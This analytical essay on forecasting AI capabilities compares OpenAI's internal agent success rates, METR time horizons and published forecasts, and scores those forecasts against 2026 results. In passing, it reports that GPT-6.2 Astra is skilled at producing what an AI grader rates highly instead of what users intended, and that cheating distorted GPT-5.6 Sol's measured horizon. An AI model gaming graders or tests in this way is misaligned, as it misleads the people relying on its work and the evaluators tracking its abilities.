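Success rates vary by a similar amount across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These results are a reason not to predict how useful a model will be from its coding benchmarks. Developers train their models most heavily on software, yet some of the lowest rates in the table are for writing and building software. OpenAI's serving systems are presumably much harder to work on than a benchmark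 problem with a ready-made test.

The rise since March could partly reflect a change in what researchers delegated, as OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For example, if agents always succeeded at 70% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, easy tasks would have to grow from about a seventh of the total to more than half to raise the average from 23% to 46%. Such a shift is possible, because researchers ran 11 times as much agent work per day in October as in May and must have found new uses for it. But OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If they also chose harder tasks within each range of lengths, the figures understate the improvement.

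The classifier could also be biased. Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. If the models OpenAI used in October already did this, an AI classifier may have counted more unsatisfactory work as successful in October than in March.

### Converting the success rates into time horizons

METR's formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into time horizons. The calculation assumes that every task in a range has the same length, the range's geometric midpoint, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one. A curve through the two success rates then gives the time horizons.

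| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much more slowly than on METR's own tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Both horizons are calculated from the same four numbers, so whether progress looks fast or slow depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

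This is because the curve became flatter. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, while in October it cut them by only about 37%. Success on long tasks rose a lot, but the flatter curve implies little change on short ones. The 80% values are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those OpenAI's figures cover.

### Naam's comparison with the index

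Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from what the published data gives, to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

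He compares these horizons with 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores, using the rule that every five points doubles the horizon. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high.

A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 ECI points by the same rule, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, AI systems would manage real research tasks of any given length about 20 months after they managed benchmark tasks of that length. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for even a large constant gap. But he makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to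 October than the forecasts implied.

The calculation from OpenAI's two ranges supports his claim at the 80% level but not at the 50% level. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth, especially when researchers were changing how they used the agents.

### What could account for a 33-fold gap

Some of the gap arises because the two measures are based on different people's working times. Kwa and colleagues timed people who knew the field but not necessarily the codebase, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the codebase's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows its systems well, dividing the 33-fold gap by those factors leaves a gap of 1.8 to 6.6 times. Naam says METR had expected a difference of up to tenfold, which would leave a gap of at least 3.3 times.

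However, nobody timed the people at OpenAI. In September the classifier estimated how long "a human" would take, which could mean a researcher on the team or a competent newcomer. If the estimates were for a newcomer, the correction for expertise would be much smaller and more of Naam's gap would remain.

Errors in the task-length estimates matter even if the estimates are right on average. Some tasks labelled as 15 minutes will really take two hours, so agents will fail more of them, and some labelled as four hours will take one, so agents will succeed at more of them. These errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which shortens the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. METR measured many of its task lengths, though often with only a few attempts, so this problem should be smaller in its data.

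Ambiguous requests have a similar effect. A model might have a 50% horizon of two hours on clear tasks, with each doubling of task length halving its odds of success. Its 80% horizon would then be 30 minutes. If 15% of requests are so unclear that the model always fails them, its overall success rate can't exceed 85%, and it must succeed at 94% of the clear tasks to reach 80% overall. The table shows the result.

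| Requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All clear | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% hopelessly unclear | 1 hour 24 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

With 21% of requests unclear, the model would have no 80% horizon, however good it became at everything else. Naam adjusts for this problem and writes that the uncertainty about it doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. But a small mistake in the adjustment would change his 16-minute figure considerably. A comparison at 50% would be less sensitive to such a mistake.

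The tasks are also selected differently. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may do a simple five-minute job themselves because explaining it would take as long, which would leave the agents with the more awkward short jobs. Excluding uncertain outcomes can also raise or lower the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

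Naam's yardstick is also partly a projection. The latest measured METR 80% horizon on his chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October models were newer and probably better than Mythos Preview, so the gap is probably larger than 15-fold, but the 15-fold figure doesn't depend on extending the five-point rule beyond the models METR had tested.

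Expertise alone could explain most of the 33-fold gap, and the other differences could explain the rest. The benchmark charts may therefore be accurate for the tasks and people METR chose, which weakens Naam's claim that they are wrong. He is still right about how to use them, because a manager whose staff know their own systems should expect a much shorter horizon than METR's and would do better to start from data like OpenAI's.

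### Why unreliable agents can still be useful

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is hard to reconcile with how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. In October the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their coding agents. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so the polls and the usage figures are both somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

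An agent can fail most of the time and still save work. Suppose it succeeds at 35% of six-hour tasks, saving an average of 2.1 hours per attempt. If writing the request and checking the result takes half an hour, the researcher gains 1.6 hours. If those steps take two hours, the gain falls to 0.1 hours. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct, so the time spent checking and correcting may determine how useful a more capable model is. Neither the ECI nor a time horizon measures this.

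The same arithmetic explains why agents are well suited to monitoring training runs. A person can quickly confirm that a run has crashed, but a subtle error in serving code may not appear until the system is under heavy load.

### Tasks that require judgement

Choosing a research direction is harder to test than work a program can check, because months can pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Newsroom America describes two tasks that METR used in its November 2026 update to try to measure progress on this kind of work.

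In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so unreleased ones may do better.

The task is close to real research work, and the judges are the people who would use the result. Its weakness for forecasting is that a model whose designs improved from hopeless to nearly usable would still score zero, much as GPT-4 scored almost nothing on a competition that later models solved. Giving partial credit for a sound idea with a flawed test would let METR measure a trend. Small samples add to the problem, since a model that produces a useful design in one of every ten attempts on average would still produce none in 20 attempts about 12% of the time.

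Scoring arguments, by contrast, produces many small judgements that testers can compare with people's, so a forecaster could track the gap between the two as it closes. But there is no answer key, and experts disagree about which philosophical arguments are good. A model might fall short because it judges badly or because its standards differ from those of the people chosen for comparison.

Reports from OpenAI's researchers are consistent with METR's results. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they attributed most of the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. They also considered themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra was a partial exception, because researchers there had developed some ideas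 in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. People may underrate a machine's part in their ideas, but these researchers did rate its help in carrying ideas out highly.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports strong but uneven results from Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of jobs. Asked to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, the model examined the software that controls the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt. Told to launch a business that would earn the user at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments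 to write the first issues.

He concludes that Fable is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but falls well behind in some important areas. These are one person's trials on tasks he picked, and no experts did the same tasks for comparison. The games worked straight away, but nobody can judge whether the newsletter was a good choice until there has been a year of sales.

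### Erdil's case against starting from present abilities

More fundamentally, extending past results may understate progress because it leaves out tasks that current systems can't do at all or do very badly, which have no rising series of scores to extend. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that most of AI's future economic value lies in those tasks.

He supports this with past forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of what existed. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do, but it didn't include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension, question answering or image generation. Someone extending that table would not have forecast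 the main uses of AI in 2025.

Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20% of tasks, and 23% of those would be worth automating, so AI takes over 4.6% of all tasks. Labour makes up half the cost of those tasks, and AI saves 30% of that labour cost. This cuts their total cost by 15%, which makes them about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives an increase in output of about 0.8%.

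Erdil considers this reasonable if language models only get somewhat better at what they already do. But the result depends heavily on which tasks count. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and 80% of those were worth automating, the formula would give more than 8% with the same saving on each task.

For tasks that AI can't yet do, he prefers to start from the human brain. The brain performs an estimated 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning to do what an adult does takes at most about 10^24 operations. Developers had already used more compute than that in training. On this view, they lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does.

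To estimate when they might find it, Erdil assumes that the search will take a total of between 10^30 FLOP, about the most that developers could already have spent, and 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He treats the total as equally likely to fall within any factor of ten in that range. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

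The estimate depends mostly on the assumed range. With an upper limit of 10^40 instead of 10^45, the same calculation gives 30% before any discount. The estimate also concerns human-level AI in general, so it is little help in forecasting a particular ability in a particular year. Erdil's historical examples are all extrapolations that failed, and he doesn't compare them with a similar list of forecasts from first principles.

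For systems trained in 2026, his disagreement with the extrapolators is smaller than it first appears. He accepts that extending a trend is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks AI can already do reasonably well, and his main warning is about forecasts more than a few years ahead. Pimpale and colleagues' curve suits a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where models had already solved many of the problems. It can't be used to forecast how well AI will design a useful evaluation, a task on which every result so far is zero.

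His approach does suggest that AI will reach human level sooner where it has plenty of training data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. Scientific reasoning should therefore come before perception and movement, and the mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction. Research judgement is harder to place because it is a form of reasoning, but there are few clear records of good and bad choices for a model to learn from.

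The logistic curve also shows why a score of zero is little help in predicting when models will succeed at a task. With a slope of 0.3, a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 15 more ECI points to reach 50%, or 13 months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts needs about 38 points, or nearly three years. In a small trial, METR would probably see no useful designs from either model. The slope for this kind of task could also be much shallower than 0.3.

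## Setting error bars and scoring forecasts against 2026 results

After choosing a curve and working out what abilities it implies, a forecaster still has to state how wrong the forecast could be. Several forecasters published ranges or dates that could be checked against 2026 results. Most questions about the year stay open until 31 December, but the results available by early December already showed which ranges were too narrow.

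### How to score a forecast

A prediction interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the result. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Those two numbers form a 60% interval.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The equivalent check for intervals is coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. A forecaster's 60% intervals should contain about 60% of results. Coverage doesn't measure whether the intervals are useful, since one as wide as "between a minute and a million hours" would always contain the result.

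The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

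Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 on average, which is 0.21. One who says 90% will average 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating an honest probability, as they do here.

Proper scoring rules can also test a measurement. A time horizon implies a chance of success on each task, so a tester can score those chances against whether the model succeeded. When Nguyen and Fithian scored their recalculated horizons this way on withheld results, the recalculated horizons performed better.

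### Why twenty AI questions are not twenty tests

Twenty questions about AI in 2026 test a forecaster less well than their number suggests, because one development can affect many of the answers. If OpenAI finds a better way to train models, scores on mathematics, coding and computer use may all rise together, and a forecaster who didn't expect it will be too low on all of them.

The effective number of independent questions is roughly

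n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between misses. If r is 0.3, twenty questions provide about as much information as three independent ones.

When forecasting questions are correlated, a low score is weaker evidence of overconfidence. With twenty 60% intervals, a calibrated forecaster expects 12 hits. If the questions were independent, the standard deviation would be 2.2, so 7 hits would be strong evidence of overconfidence. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 5.7, and 7 hits could easily be bad luck.

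Cotra's forecasts for 2025 fit this pattern. In December 2024 she answered five questions about benchmarks in a survey by AI Digest, and she overestimated progress on nearly all of them. The main exception was FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, roughly a week after she answered.

She erred in the other direction on revenue, predicting that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, when Sage's figure was $30.5 billion. She suspects that Sage's baseline for 2024 was too low, which would make her miss smaller. Adding a question about revenue or adoption therefore tests a forecaster's skill better than adding a sixth benchmark.

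Forecasts from different years also help, because each year has its own surprises. A forecaster who did badly in 2025 and well in 2026 may have improved, or may have held the same views, which events then matched more closely.

### Cotra's forecast for December 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with final scores due after the year ends. Cotra's own 2026 forecasts can already be compared with some results.

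Her median for the 50% horizon was 24 hours. A forecast of this kind needs a curve that treats doubling and halving as equally large changes, because a horizon grows by multiplication and can't fall below zero. The usual choice is a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the horizon. On a bell curve the 20th and 80th percentiles lie 0.842 standard deviations either side of the middle, so the standard deviation is

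ln(40/15) / (2 × 0.842) = 0.58

The log-normal curve then gives these chances.

| Horizon by the end of 2026 | Chance of at least this much |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 19% |
| 85 hours | 1.5% |
| 100 hours | 0.7% |

So her January numbers imply about a 1% chance of 100 hours or more. Seven weeks later, in March, her best guess for the kind of software task in METR's suite was 100 hours or more, if anyone could still measure it.

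Part of the contrast comes from the choice of a log-normal curve. Cotra stated only three percentiles, which only weakly constrain the extremes. A curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, applied to the logarithm) passes through the same 20th and 80th percentiles but gives about a 3% chance of 100 hours. She also expected that METR could no longer measure the horizon accurately at her 80th percentile, so she had some doubts about the upper end. Still, no reasonable curve through her percentiles makes 100 hours likely.

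She changed her mind mostly because of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would end it still failing half the time on 24-hour tasks.

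Cotra also questioned whether a task's length in hours would keep measuring its difficulty. An hour of debugging is hard to split up, but a project of several months usually breaks down into pieces of a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and make progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Even a small chance that it works is a reason to put more probability on very long horizons, because horizons could then rise much faster than in the past.

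The latest result is between her two forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours, as reported by Faisal, is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast, so Astra had reached the upper edge of her 60% interval by September. METR's latest doubling time implies 85 hours by the end of December, to which her January forecast gives only a 1.5% chance. Reaching 100 hours would take a doubling every 90 days. Her January forecast was too low unless progress stalled after September, but her March forecast may be somewhat too high.

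Her ECI forecast did better. The record was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. Astra scored 167 in September. Her two forecasts were also slightly inconsistent. The horizon doubles roughly every five ECI points, so a 15-point rise means three doublings, from Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes to about 39 hours. Comparing the two forecasts in January would have suggested a median nearer 40 hours than 24.

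### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have underestimated AI by much more than this. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four machine-learning benchmarks. They predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

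Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasts were much closer on the other two benchmarks, and slightly too high on one of them, which tests how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. The error was therefore specific to language models, whose scores were about to rise together.

The MATH result depended on one model, Minerva, which Google published in the last two days before the deadline. Minerva was a language model trained further on mathematical and scientific text. If Google had waited a week, the forecast would have looked much better, even though the forecasters would have understood AI no better. Every question with a fixed closing date has this weakness, which is another reason to judge a forecaster on more than one date.

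The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Its panels put METR's 80% time horizon at 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. The longest such horizon METR had measured reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, and Naam's chart shows 4 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the lower figure, it would reach about 6 hours in December, and if it doubled every four months, about 10. The panels' forecast could therefore be right only if progress almost stopped in May.

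FRI's panels also forecast scores that were too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. FRI has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The misses on LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon are not fully independent evidence, because programming ability is a large part of what METR's horizon measures.

The Think Fast study contains a similar error about models that answer without written reasoning. It projected that their time horizon would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a range of 8 minutes to an hour for Astra, which includes the projected 30 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

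### Forecasts that were too high

In 2025 several well-informed forecasters made the opposite mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, based on large increases in reinforcement learning and bigger training runs. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that this could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Eight hours was a possible outcome, not his median forecast, but he had expected more progress on software than he saw, and he substantially lowered his probability of human-level AI before 2029.

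Greenblatt had a reasonable case. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than before, but a single jump with o3 could explain the difference. Later that year, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by then about a 6% chance. Greenblatt's Brier score on that question will be 0.88 if powerful AI arrives by then and 0.004 if it doesn't. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

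AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, set out a detailed path to superhuman AI. Commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) checked two of its numbers that August. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from about 64% at publication to 85% by the end of August. The actual best score was 75%, so scores had risen about half as far as predicted. The scenario's fastest curve for the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, which then held the record for the 50% horizon, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ninth of the predicted value.

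The AI Futures Project graded the scenario itself in early 2026 and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored especially badly. This puzzled a reader on the project's site, who had felt that progress in late 2025 was faster than expected. The scenario's predictions for the length of tasks AI can complete were still too high in 2026. As Naam reads its chart, AI should by now complete software tasks that take people months, but METR's latest figure is a week.

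The community median date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting website Metaculus has also moved later, from 2026 soon after GPT-4 came out to 23 August 2028 as of 26 July 2026. This is weaker evidence of over-optimism than it seems, because the date depends partly on whether anyone arranges the required tests. A single system must pass a form of Turing test, do well on a language-comprehension test and the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Developers have little reason to put one system through all of these.

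Cotra and Greenblatt both expected somewhat too much from 2025 and too little from 2026. It makes sense to correct a forecast after a miss, but one slow year provides little independent information. Forecasters who move their median by the full size of the last error will often do so just as the error changes direction.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough for others to follow each change. Its milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), another milestone, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone for all its research than have the best human researchers with no AI.

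| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group: most likely year for an intelligence explosion 2027, median 2028 |
| December 2025 | New model: full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the old model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of an SAR before 2029 |
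| November 2026 | All the forecasters: an SAR will likely arrive in 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains the first row. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, but the scenario kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. Longterm Wiki reports the group's complaint that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had moved.

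AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows that the longer timelines of December 2025 reflected a real change. Much of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, partly because of METR's enlarged task suite and results for newer models such as Opus 4.6.

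In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier and said that its improved model and evidence made it somewhat more confident. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a 1.7x speed-up from AI, based on METR's subsequent report on Anthropic. The August model had given that speed-up a probability of less than 4%, even in Kokotajlo's aggressive version. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whose predictions about speed-up had scored badly at the start of the year.

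They then used several methods to forecast an SAR.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI raises their productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
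| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software alone can sustain the acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November | median February 2027 |

Based on these results and other evidence, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They assumed throughout that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

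### Whether the November revision was an overreaction

A forecaster who gives a claim less than a 4% chance and then sees good evidence for it has to raise that probability. Bayes' rule gives the new probability from the original one and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

| How many times likelier the report is if the speed-up is at least 1.7x | Probability after reading it |
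|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 100 | 81% |

METR's report would have to be 24 times more likely with such a speed-up than without it to raise the probability of the speed-up to 50%. METR allowed for a much smaller speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so outsiders can hardly judge whether the right ratio is 3 or 100.

The starting probability matters too. The 4% came from a model, and the forecasters presumably doubted the model somewhat. If they started at 10% instead, a report ten times more likely in the fast world would be enough to bring them to 53%.

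The last method in the group's table ignores this uncertainty, because keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7x treats METR's estimate as exact. It also selects runs from the extreme end of the model's range, which may have other unusual properties that bring the SAR closer. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong and reached no firm conclusion, so the remaining runs may be fast for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic.

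The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent forecasts would be, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. If those figures exaggerate what AI contributes, most of the forecast dates move later together, just as one shared error can make the forecasts for twenty benchmark questions all wrong at once.

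In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi defends the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, yet Anthropic had already published estimates of 1.5x and 1.7x for its total acceleration. On this view, forecasters had changed their estimates too little in the preceding months, and the November move looked abrupt because it made up for that.

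A forecaster with a wide range of possible dates should sometimes make large revisions, so a large revision is not in itself a sign of poor forecasting. A good forecaster's revisions should, however, be hard to predict, because someone who says 30% today and expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. These four revisions are too few to show a bias.

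Others objected to the evidence itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". Some critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

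There is also published evidence on the other side. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. This makes it harder to believe that AI will replace every researcher within a few months, but it does not contradict METR, because an AI can speed up research without being able to replace an employee.

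Moving the forecasts earlier was sound, but the confidence in 2027 is harder to justify because it depends on METR's central estimate being about right and the speed-up continuing to grow. Half of the runs in the group's filtered model have an SAR by the end of February 2027, so those runs will have been wrong if Anthropic still depends on human researchers that spring.

### A working procedure

One way to set error bars is to base them on the misses above. Cotra's question about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 can serve as an example, although picking the inputs is easier in December than it was in January.

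The forecaster first writes down exactly what will settle the question, including the success rate, the task suite, the harness and how to count cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how cheating was counted, so without a rule set in advance, very different forecasts could be scored as correct.

The next step is to use several curves instead of one. METR's three fitting windows gave forecasts of 22, 45 and 124 hours for the end of 2026. Equal weights are a reasonable default if past tests don't clearly favour one window. Averaging the logarithms of the three forecasts gives a median of about 50 hours.

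The forecaster then estimates each source of error separately. Errors that multiply the horizon become additive on a logarithmic scale, so if they are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Source of error | Basis | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | spread of the three projections | 0.71 |
| Measurement at the start | interval for Opus 4.5, 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 0.34 |
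| Measurement at the end | assumed to be the same | 0.34 |
| All three | | 0.86 |

The figure in the third row is probably too small. In its January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The result for a model that can do week-long tasks depends on those estimates much more than Opus 4.5's did. METR also found that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

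A forecaster can then use past errors to decide how much to widen the total. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four 90% intervals missed. If such intervals really contain only half of results, they are too narrow by a factor of 1.64/0.67, or about 2.4. But four questions from a single year can't establish that rate, so a forecaster might choose a smaller factor by judgement, such as 1.3, and revise it as results from more years come in.

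With that factor, the standard deviation becomes 1.12. The 60% interval runs from about 19 to 127 hours, and the chance of 100 hours or more is 27%, compared with about 1% on Cotra's curve. The 90% interval runs from 8 to more than 300 hours. That width is reasonable because the forecasts from the three fitting windows alone differ by more than a factor of five.

The interval score shows whether the extra width improved the forecast. For a 60% interval, the score is the width plus five times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval, and lower is better. Measured in logarithms, Cotra's interval has a width of 0.98 and the wider one 1.88. Cotra's interval scores better if the year ends at 40 hours, but the wider one scores better above about 48 hours. At 85 hours, Cotra's interval scores 4.7 and the wider one 1.88.

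A forecast about real work needs another error term for converting the forecast hours into hours of real work, and this conversion also lowers the median. METR's contractor timings and Naam's comparison gave gaps of 5-fold to 33-fold. If the ratio has a 90% chance of being between 5 and 35, its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 13. The median of 50 hours then becomes just under 4 hours of work for someone who knows the job, with a 60% interval from about 1.3 to 11 hours.

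OpenAI's success rates for October imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes, which is inside that range. This agreement doesn't test the method, because Naam's ratio came from the same data. Keeping translation separate is still useful, because if METR's horizons rise as expected but agents remain poor at OpenAI's tasks, the forecaster can correct the ratio without changing the trend.

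The last step is to decide, before new results arrive, how they will change the forecast. One rule is to reweight the curves by how well each predicted the new measurement. If a curve's projection misses by z standard deviations, the forecaster multiplies that curve's weight by e^(−z²/2), then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%. The table applies this rule to Astra's result of 40 hours. The fourth column uses only the two measurement errors, which combine to 0.49, and the last column doubles them because METR had changed its tasks.

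| Fitting window | Projection for 3 September | Weight before | Weight after | Weight after, with twice the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 14 hours | 33% | 6% | 23% |
| Since 2023 | 24 hours | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| Since 2024 | 49 hours | 33% | 58% | 41% |

Astra's result alone leaves the slow trend with almost no weight under the smaller error, but with almost a quarter of the weight under the larger one. Forecasters therefore have to choose the error before they see the result, because otherwise they could pick whichever error gives the answer they prefer.

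Forecasters can apply the same discipline to evidence that outsiders can't check. They could decide in advance to treat a heavily redacted report as at most ten times likelier if its conclusion is true than if it is false. In November, that rule would have raised the estimated chance of a 1.7x speed-up from 4% to 29%, and the estimate could have risen further if Anthropic published what it had removed.
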